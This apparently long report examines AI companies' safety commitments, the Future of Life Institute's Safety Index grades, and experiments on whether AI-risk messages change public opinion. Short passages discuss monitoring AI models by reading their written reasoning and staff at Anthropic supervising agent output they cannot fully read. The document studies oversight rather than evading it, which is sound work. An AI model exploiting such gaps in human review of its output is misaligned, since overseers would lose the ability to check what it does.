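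A promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away. Anthropic gave up its promise early in 2026. In the prospectus for its share offering that autumn, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own framework's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes. The timing is consistent with either of two explanations, that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become hard, or that it had concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

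American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the important risks to their business in prospectuses and annual reports. Lawyers draft these lists with lawsuits in mind. An investor who loses money may sue over a risk that the company left out, but nobody gains much by suing over a listed risk that never happened. Lawyers therefore list risks generously, and often copy one another's wording.

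A company's mention of AI in its list of risks to investors is weak evidence that its directors are worried. If the number of large companies mentioning AI doubled in a year, the cause could be wider use of AI, a new lawsuit that alarmed the lawyers, or companies copying each other. Leaving a risk out is also weak evidence that directors are unconcerned about it. For example, a company gains no legal protection by warning of human extinction, because no shareholders would be left to sue.

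Specific facts in a filing are more reliable, because a company can get into serious trouble for misstating them. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. This is good evidence of how the company works, but it can be used as a warning or a sales pitch. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of boasting to investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage" while its executives warn the public about it.

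### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

In its index, the institute tries to judge companies on more than their promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. A panel of seven unpaid experts then graded the companies.

The 37 indicators covered six domains: information sharing (10), current harms (9), risk assessment (6), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), and governance and accountability (4). The reviewers graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

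| Company | Overall | Score | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
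| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | D- |

Letter grades can make a tiny change look important. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all six domains count equally, the overall score is an average of 42 grades (seven reviewers times six domains), and one reviewer raising one grade from C to C+ adds 0.3/42, or about 0.007. Three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+ again. xAI's fall depends less on small changes in grading, because it scored 0.65 and a D starts at 1.0.

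The three leaders did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, where the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They questioned two popular approaches, studying a model's internal workings and reading the reasoning it writes out, because "detection is not prevention." That seems a little harsh, since detecting a problem is still useful if someone is able and willing to act on it. But it is useful only then, which again raises the question of who can stop a release.

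A company can get a low grade for existential safety without having behaved badly. If nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, a company could do everything currently possible and still fail an absolute standard. The reviewers would presumably reply that the company shouldn't be building such a system in that case. Both points can be true, and the D+ doesn't distinguish between them.

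Reviewers can also give credit only for what they can see, so a secretive company would score badly even if its internal procedures were careful. This may lower the scores of DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies, which have published no safety frameworks.

A more obvious objection is that the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns for stricter laws. A finding that companies are doing well without such laws would do little to help its case. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. It calls the index impartial but also says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". The reviewers it chose include David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur, who founded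 a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

The ranking is harder to dismiss than the grades, because a strict panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing their order. The institute's leaders also don't appear to have arranged the order to suit themselves, since the panel put Anthropic first in July and Tegmark called it "the most guilty" of the AI companies in November. The index is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's practices are better than xAI's by the standards of people worried about AI, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic deserves a C+ rather than a B. A panel that included people who think the alarm is misplaced might grade every company higher or drop existential safety as a category.

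### Where conduct departs from words

The reviewers describe several cases in which companies' actions didn't match their statements. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sent the public reassuring messages that didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider.

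Staffing offers a more direct comparison. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. These hours cover all kinds of work, so they don't measure the effort that went into safety, but they show how far Anthropic has automated its own operations while its executives warn about automated AI research.

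There may also be a problem with human oversight. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. This may work well, but people at a company known for its caution already supervise much of the work without reading it.

### Why warn of catastrophe and keep building?

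Perhaps the warnings are sincere and the companies feel trapped by competition. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they and a rival both race ahead, 9% if they alone slow down, and 2% if both do. Slowing down alone would mean giving up their market to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while a joint slowdown would reduce it by eight. Leaders who believed these numbers might well keep building while asking governments to slow everyone down, and might drop a promise to pause alone.

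Even if a company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, that would prevent 80 million expected deaths, which is a lot to weigh against its revenue. The leaders therefore also need to claim that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer than it would be without that company, perhaps by discovering safety techniques that others copy or by influencing the rules. The Future of Life Institute thinks Anthropic does the opposite by driving the race. It cites a report by the evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. If Anthropic's work also makes its rivals hurry, then slowing down alone would reduce the risk by more than a point, and competition would be a much weaker excuse.

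A more cynical explanation is that the warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. In 2023, Anthropic both pitched investors on AI that teaches itself and publicly warned about using AI to do AI research. But if the warnings were marketing, executives would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, says the reverse. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down for the press. He is only one person, and since he quit over the danger, he may have talked mostly with colleagues who shared his fears, but he had no obvious reason to promote a company he was leaving and criticising.

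The idea that warnings about AI are marketing also doesn't easily explain why the index's reviewers found reassuring messages at three other companies. If fear sold AI, those companies would be passing up sales. The public isn't an enthusiastic audience either. In an Anthropic survey that Futurum Group discusses, just 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is built and used. Investors are a better target for such marketing, because they can be frightened of a technology and still want to invest in it.

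The companies might instead want favourable rules. A large company can afford audits and lawyers that would bankrupt a small competitor, and one that helps to write a national law can use it to override stricter state laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to back a major Californian safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and critics said a leaked draft of Anthropic's own proposed bill would weaken the states' efforts. A company seeking easy rules would be expected to act this way, but one that feared catastrophe could also object to a badly drafted bill or prefer one national law to fifty state laws. Which provisions Anthropic opposed matters more than the fact that it objected. If they were the ones that would have cost it most and done most for safety, it is more likely that the company wanted favourable rules.

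A company, or even one person, can have all three motives. A chief executive can fear AI, notice that saying so impresses investors, and favour the version of a law that would cost his company least. The evidence so far suggests that many people inside these companies probably do believe the warnings. Marketing can't fully explain them, because some of the starkest come from individuals who gain little by them. But sincere fear among staff doesn't determine how a company will act. Companies have weakened their promises to pause, which suggests that they often don't act on such fears when doing so would be expensive.

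Internal documents would help to tell the motives apart, because executives who exaggerate in public should sound calmer in private emails and board papers. Figures on how much computing power each company gives to safety research would also help, since that power can't be used to build or sell products. Lobbying records could show whether a company supports rules that would restrict it more than its rivals. The strongest evidence would be a company that held back a profitable model for months, without publicizing the delay, while its competitors released theirs.

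## Experiments on whether risk arguments change minds

Researchers and campaigners have tested whether warnings about AI persuade people by giving them arguments that AI could be catastrophic and then asking what they think. In four such studies, people spent between a few minutes and about an hour with the arguments. Most of the results show more worry, but they range from an average change of about one percentage point to increased concern in four-fifths of readers. The four-fifths figure comes from the study with the weakest design.

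### A few minutes of reading or video

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study of 100 people in the United States. Each person read one of four short texts about AI risk, such as a summary of experts' warnings or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The whole survey, including the reading, took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Eighty-one percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

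Wilson concludes that public concern about AI is "highly tractable" (easy to influence) and that campaigners should build a mass movement, but his study supports little of this. Wilson didn't measure how concerned readers were beforehand, so the 79% figure relies on their own account of how a text had affected them. The question offered three ways to say "more concerned" (slightly, moderately or much) and only one way to say "less". Twenty-seven percent chose "slightly", the easiest answer for someone who felt no change but wanted to be helpful. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family, who may well have known what answer he hoped for.

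Wilson assigned the texts at random, but everyone read a warning of some kind. He could therefore compare the texts with each other, and found no significant difference, but the randomisation can't show whether reading a warning has more effect than reading nothing.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, improved on this by asking people for their views before and after they saw news articles or videos about AI and extinction. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study, in which Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults. She recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and ran ten surveys of 50 people, each using either articles or videos. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more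 than articles.

Georgiadis also asked people to list events they thought could cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it (26% to 64% across surveys). This measure tends to overstate persuasion, because it counts people who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, and some people would reorder such a list at random if asked twice. People who have just watched a video about AI causing human extinction will also think of AI when asked what could cause it, whether or not they believed the video.

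### What a control group would change

Neither study had a control group, so both probably overstate how persuasive the material was. Suppose a campaign group shows people a film about AI risk. On a worry scale from 0 to 100, their average is 30 beforehand and 42 afterwards, and the group announces a 12-point gain. But suppose a researcher had sent a random half of the recruits to a film about bees instead, and their average had gone from 30 to 38. These people never saw the warning, so something else must have raised their worry by 8 points. Perhaps the first questionnaire got them thinking about AI, or a frightening story was in the news that day. The same thing would have happened to the people who saw the AI film. The treatment effect is what remains after subtracting it:

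(42 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 12 − 8 = 4 points.

Two-thirds of the announced gain did not come from the film. A control group's answers can also fall, in which case a before-and-after comparison understates the message's effect. In a study that lasts a few minutes, though, a rise seems more likely, because being asked about extinction can prompt people to think about it. Nobody knows how much of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise would remain after subtracting the change in a control group.

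Even the 4 points in the example may be too high, because only the people who watched the AI film could guess what the researcher hoped to hear. To separate this demand effect from persuasion, a researcher needs a control group that gets the same hint but no real argument.

### Arguments with and without objections

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers in 2023, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

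In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% (about 100) raised theirs and 15% (about 75) lowered theirs. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least this large between the number moving up and the number moving down would still occur about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates, but fairly good evidence that any increase was small.

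One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Only two of the ten real arguments did worse at raising risk estimates, and respondents rated the decoy the third most compelling. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that it rated highly because it really is a compelling argument that AI will make music. If so, the "compelling" scores are useless as a measure of persuasion, but this wouldn't explain why two real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates. That could be due to chance, since only about 45 people read each argument. Even so, the decoy result is a reason not to treat a small rise in estimates after a message as proof that people followed its reasoning.

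The first round of the test, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, produced the opposite result. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their answers were as likely to go up as down, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. The two versions went to different people in different rounds instead of to random halves of one group, so other differences might have contributed, but the counterarguments are the most obvious explanation.

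This matters for campaigners because, outside a survey, people who hear a warning about AI often hear a rebuttal soon afterwards, so an effect measured with a one-sided text may shrink or reverse in public debate. However, the counterarguments in the test had the advantage of coming last. One reader suggested following each of them with a reply. That might restore the original effect, or it might only show that people side with whatever they read most recently.

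How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some respondents typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. Buttons also distort the size of changes, since a move from 6% to 24% doesn't show up, while a move from 24% to 26% looks like a large one.

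These format effects are another reason to distrust small shifts in probability. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar but much larger effect when it compared percentages with odds. The 13.5% and 20.3% in the Observatory's study are also subject to format effects, so they are better evidence that people's estimates rose than of what anyone believed at either point.

### An hour at Harvard

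*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience at the start and end of a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended the event, which took place on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

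Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

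The results depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

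The most likely explanation is that people who already knew the arguments heard little that was new. The groups started with similar estimates, so the well-informed had about as much room to raise theirs. The pattern is also some evidence of real persuasion, since politeness towards the speaker would presumably have affected well-read guests too. The fall among the self-described experts is not yet evidence of anything, because it is based on only two people.

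Among the AI experts in Severin Field's survey, those less familiar with AI risk tended to be less concerned about it. But in the Harvard audience, people who had read a great deal about AI risk didn't start with higher estimates of it than those who had read a little. This may be because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so even those who had read little may already have been worried.

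The audience was more worried than most people. Its median estimate before the event was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question, although the Harvard version added the assumption that nobody would interfere with the companies. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement rose from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The event shows that an hour of argument can make sympathetic people more certain, but not how it would affect a sceptical or uninterested audience.

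The sizes of the shifts are rough because the survey offered seven ranges and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A person who went from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a 20-point rise. Among the fifteen people with little prior knowledge, the 12-point average would result if nine moved up one such range each and the other six did not move.

People who were unimpressed may also have left early. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the analysis excludes them. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would fall from about 6 points to about 4, so early departures alone probably don't explain the result. Demand effects are harder to rule out, because the study had no control group and people answered the second survey in the room where they had just listened to the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that guests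 may have felt social pressure, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove.

Unlike in AI Impacts' first round, estimates rose at Harvard even though the audience heard objections. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates may have risen because Soares could answer each objection on the spot. If so, it matters more for campaigners whether someone answers counterarguments than whether people hear them, but the two audiences were too different to be sure.

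*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a test by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. People who think the alarm is misplaced sometimes object that even a successful warning does harm by drawing attention away from problems such as bias and surveillance. The result is evidence against the simple idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but the paper points out that it leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts research money and regulators' time, which are limited.

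### What people think after a balanced briefing

A deliberative forum gives people much more time and is supposed to favour neither side. The organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, send them briefing papers with arguments for and against several proposals, and let them discuss the proposals in small groups. The groups question experts who disagree, and everyone answers the same survey before and after the forum.

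Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several forums on AI, many of them with Meta. After these events people became more positive about AI, not less. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national samples by the share of participants who thought AI had positive effects on their lives:

| Year and subject | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
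| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4 |
| 2023, chatbots | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +9 |
| 2023, chatbots | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +5 |
| 2023, chatbots | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +5 |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +12 |
| 2024, AI agents | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +12 |
| 2024, AI agents | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8 |
| 2024, AI agents | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +12 |
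| 2024, AI agents | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1 |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9 |

The forums and the exposure studies covered different subjects, so their results don't show that warnings frighten people only until they hear the other side. Forum participants discussed whether a chatbot should flirt or what smart glasses should record, and the question in the table is about AI's effect on their own lives. A person could leave a weekend forum thinking that chatbots are useful, and an evening with Soares thinking that superintelligence would be fatal, without contradicting herself.

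Participants also didn't become more permissive as they became more positive. Among the 319 Americans at the 2025 forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. A separate forum that November covered AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India and six companies as partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards such as having to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

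Some of the rise in positive answers may come from people who had no opinion at the start. At the glasses forum, the share who wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%. "Don't know" answers fell by 7 points, while opposition fell by only 2 and the average rating barely moved, so the change came mostly from unsure people picking an answer. The 9-point rise in positive views of AI at the same event could partly have the same cause.

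The share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so some of their new optimism may come from using a chatbot rather than from weighing arguments.

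The 2023 forum also had a control group that answered both surveys without attending. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how people rated a proposal to let chatbots use someone's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average rating fell by 0.97 points and the control group's fell by 0.37, so attending the forum accounted for only about 0.6 points of the fall. The American control group changed its ratings more than the participants did on whether a chatbot assistant should be able to give answers that some people find offensive (a fall of 0.58 points against 0.14).

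The forum would have looked far more influential without a control group. American participants' ratings changed significantly, meaning by more than chance would easily explain, on 16 of the 36 proposals. After subtracting the control group's changes, Chang and colleagues found significant effects on only four, when chance alone would produce about two. Some of the other twelve changes may have been real, because comparing two groups leaves more room for random error than following one. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about seven, so deliberation did change some views, though few of the changes in the United States can be identified with confidence.

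The control group is also an imperfect comparison, because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in the subject, and perhaps more likely to change their minds when given new information, than people who only fill in a survey.

Critics could also object that Meta organised forums about chatbots and AI glasses, both of which it sells. An advisory committee vetted the briefing papers. Most participants thought the discussion platform tried to ensure that they considered opposing arguments, although 20% of those at the glasses forum said it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The choice of subject is a bigger problem than any bias in the papers, because discussing how AI glasses should behave presupposes that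 companies will make them. Nobody knows which way opinion would move after a weekend spent discussing whether companies should build superintelligence.

Stanford has also held a forum on regulation rather than Meta's products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 event, which covered a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. It had 202 participants from across the country and 273 controls, enough to detect large changes. The separate Colorado group had only 52 participants and 67 controls. If about half of the Colorado participants and half of the controls supported a proposal, the margin of error on the difference would be 18 points.

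In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals on AI at a four-day citizens' assembly (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In a survey of 734 people beforehand, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The five issues the assembly chose were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible practices. Loss of control wasn't among them, but in their opening message the participants called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to decide things by itself. The proposals show what the group could agree on after four days, but not how far any of them changed their minds.

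Two online projects looked for changes of mind. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the share of participants who thought the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants rose every time the researchers measured it. Agreeing was flattering to participants, who had just spent time supplying such insights, so demand effects are a serious possibility. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a balanced discussion of AI governance by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. Opinions moved closer together on some of the five statements, but on one of them participants stayed almost as divided as the scale allowed.

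### Whether the change lasts

Follow-up surveys appear to be rare in research on AI risk messages. Wilson, the Observatory, AI Impacts and the Harvard team all measured opinion immediately after people read, watched or heard the arguments, and the 2023 Stanford forum relied on a single survey after the event. Their results therefore don't show whether any changes in opinion lasted. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to persist. If that applied to the Observatory's result, 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain, minus any change a control group would have shown.

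Longer follow-ups are possible. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes an unusually large deliberation experiment in which researchers returned to participants a year later, around the American midterm elections, to study whether taking part had influenced their votes. The experiment was apparently not about AI, so its results may not carry over. Most voters have heard about the main election issues for years, whereas someone new to AI risk may hear one alarming talk and then nothing more, or may start noticing the subject everywhere.

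Fading effects are hard to measure partly because researchers need much larger samples to detect them. On a question that splits people evenly, a 4-point margin of error for the difference between two groups requires about 1,200 people in each group. If the effect then halves from 4 points to 2, a 2-point margin requires about 4,800 in each group, or 9,600 in total, who are still willing to answer a month later. If a quarter of participants drop out before then, the study has to start with about 12,800.

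Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 responses, or $1.57 each. At that price, surveying 12,800 people once and 9,600 of them again would cost about $35,000, far less than the Future of Life Institute's multimillion-dollar campaign.

Events outside the experiments may change opinion more than the experiments do. In 2023, before their forum began, 49.8% of the American participants thought AI had positive effects on their lives. In 2025, a new group of Americans started at 38.2% and rose to 47.2% after deliberating. The two groups contained different people, so some of the 11.6-point gap between their starting figures could be chance. But if most of it is real, two years of living with AI and reading about it lowered opinion by more than the 9 points the 2025 forum raised it.

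## Experiments that compare one message with another

Campaigners for stricter AI rules disagree about whether to warn people of extinction or of nearer harms such as lost jobs, though people on both sides may fear the same thing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want policies against catastrophic risk and write that they were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger." But they think most people react differently, and they advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children.

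### How jobs beat extinction

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Some described a risk, while others cited a consensus or told a story. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

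Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People have to choose between messages, so they can't rate all of them highly. The simplest score takes the number of times people picked a message as best, subtracts the number of times they picked it as worst, then divides the result by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this test would have appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). If people picked one as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be 700/3,500, or 0.2.

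Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think the jobs messages did well because inflation and living costs already made Americans anxious about work. Children's safety worries people in both parties, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Extinction, by contrast, lacks an immediate personal stake.

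Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every demographic group. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One unpopular message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

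### Popular messages and persuasive ones

MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer, but a preferred message doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Suppose a truck driver already expects AI to take his job. He picks the jobs message as the most compelling because it describes his own worry, but it tells him nothing new and he does nothing differently. He picks the extinction message as the least compelling because it sounds far-fetched, but it leaves him slightly more worried about extinction. MaxDiff would rank jobs first and extinction last, while an experiment that measured changes in concern would rank extinction above jobs.

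The scores are also relative, so they don't show whether all 18 messages, some of them or none made people more likely to sign a petition. Researchers would need a control group and a count of signatures to find out. AI Impacts' test of eleven arguments gives a reason to expect scores and signatures to differ, since respondents rated an argument about AI-made music the third most compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise a further doubt about jobs, the top-ranked theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs can therefore rank first and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative. Children may be the safer theme for a campaign, since all three messages about them scored similarly well.

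The test is still useful for predicting which messages people will pay attention to. Outside a survey, people choose what to read, and they may skip a warning they find less compelling than everything around it, even if reading it would have persuaded them.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences, which they found in a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 subjects. A statistical model sorted them into 20 groups by their answers, and the researchers looked for groups that were worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, are educated, use AI a lot and often protest, but fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions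 and worry more about society than about their own work.

These groups are probably easier to mobilise than most people, because the researchers selected them for being worried and politically active. But that doesn't show which message would mobilise them. World Guardians might respond well to warnings about catastrophe, because 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in warfare and 60% think there is too little regulation.

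### Why extinction might be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI improving itself faster and faster feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage better with information they can relate to their own lives, which is difficult with an event nobody has experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from other fields and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

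The theory about death fits their own examples poorly. Their search data show far more interest in suicides linked to AI than in AI extinction, even though suicide is also a reminder of death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and say it succeeded because people knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, the film worked because the danger was familiar, and thoughts of death did not stop it.

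The evidence on personal relevance is better, but it concerns other topics. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. A random third of participants wrote such a story, another third read an expert's story on the same topic, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

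| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed policy views much more for satellites than for AI, so a campaigner who makes AI risk feel personal can't assume that support for a law will follow. Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects on closeness among people who knew little about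 the subject, and the same tendency for policy views. This is encouraging for anyone explaining an unfamiliar danger such as loss of control.

These experiments suggest that people do struggle to see AI risk as personally relevant, but that communicators can make it easier. A person who can't imagine human extinction can still imagine her own bank, hospital and phone failing because of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

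"Near" can also refer to time instead of the kind of harm. Choi found in 2023 that people perceived more risk when they read that AI's effects would come in the near future rather than the distant future. A warning about extinction can also be near in time, if the person giving it expects a catastrophe within five years. Trippenbach and colleagues' themes combine the two meanings, so their test can't show how much extinction scored low because it seemed far off.

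### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics oppose extinction warnings because they expect such warnings to draw concern away from present harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology. One randomly assigned group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

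The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
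| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

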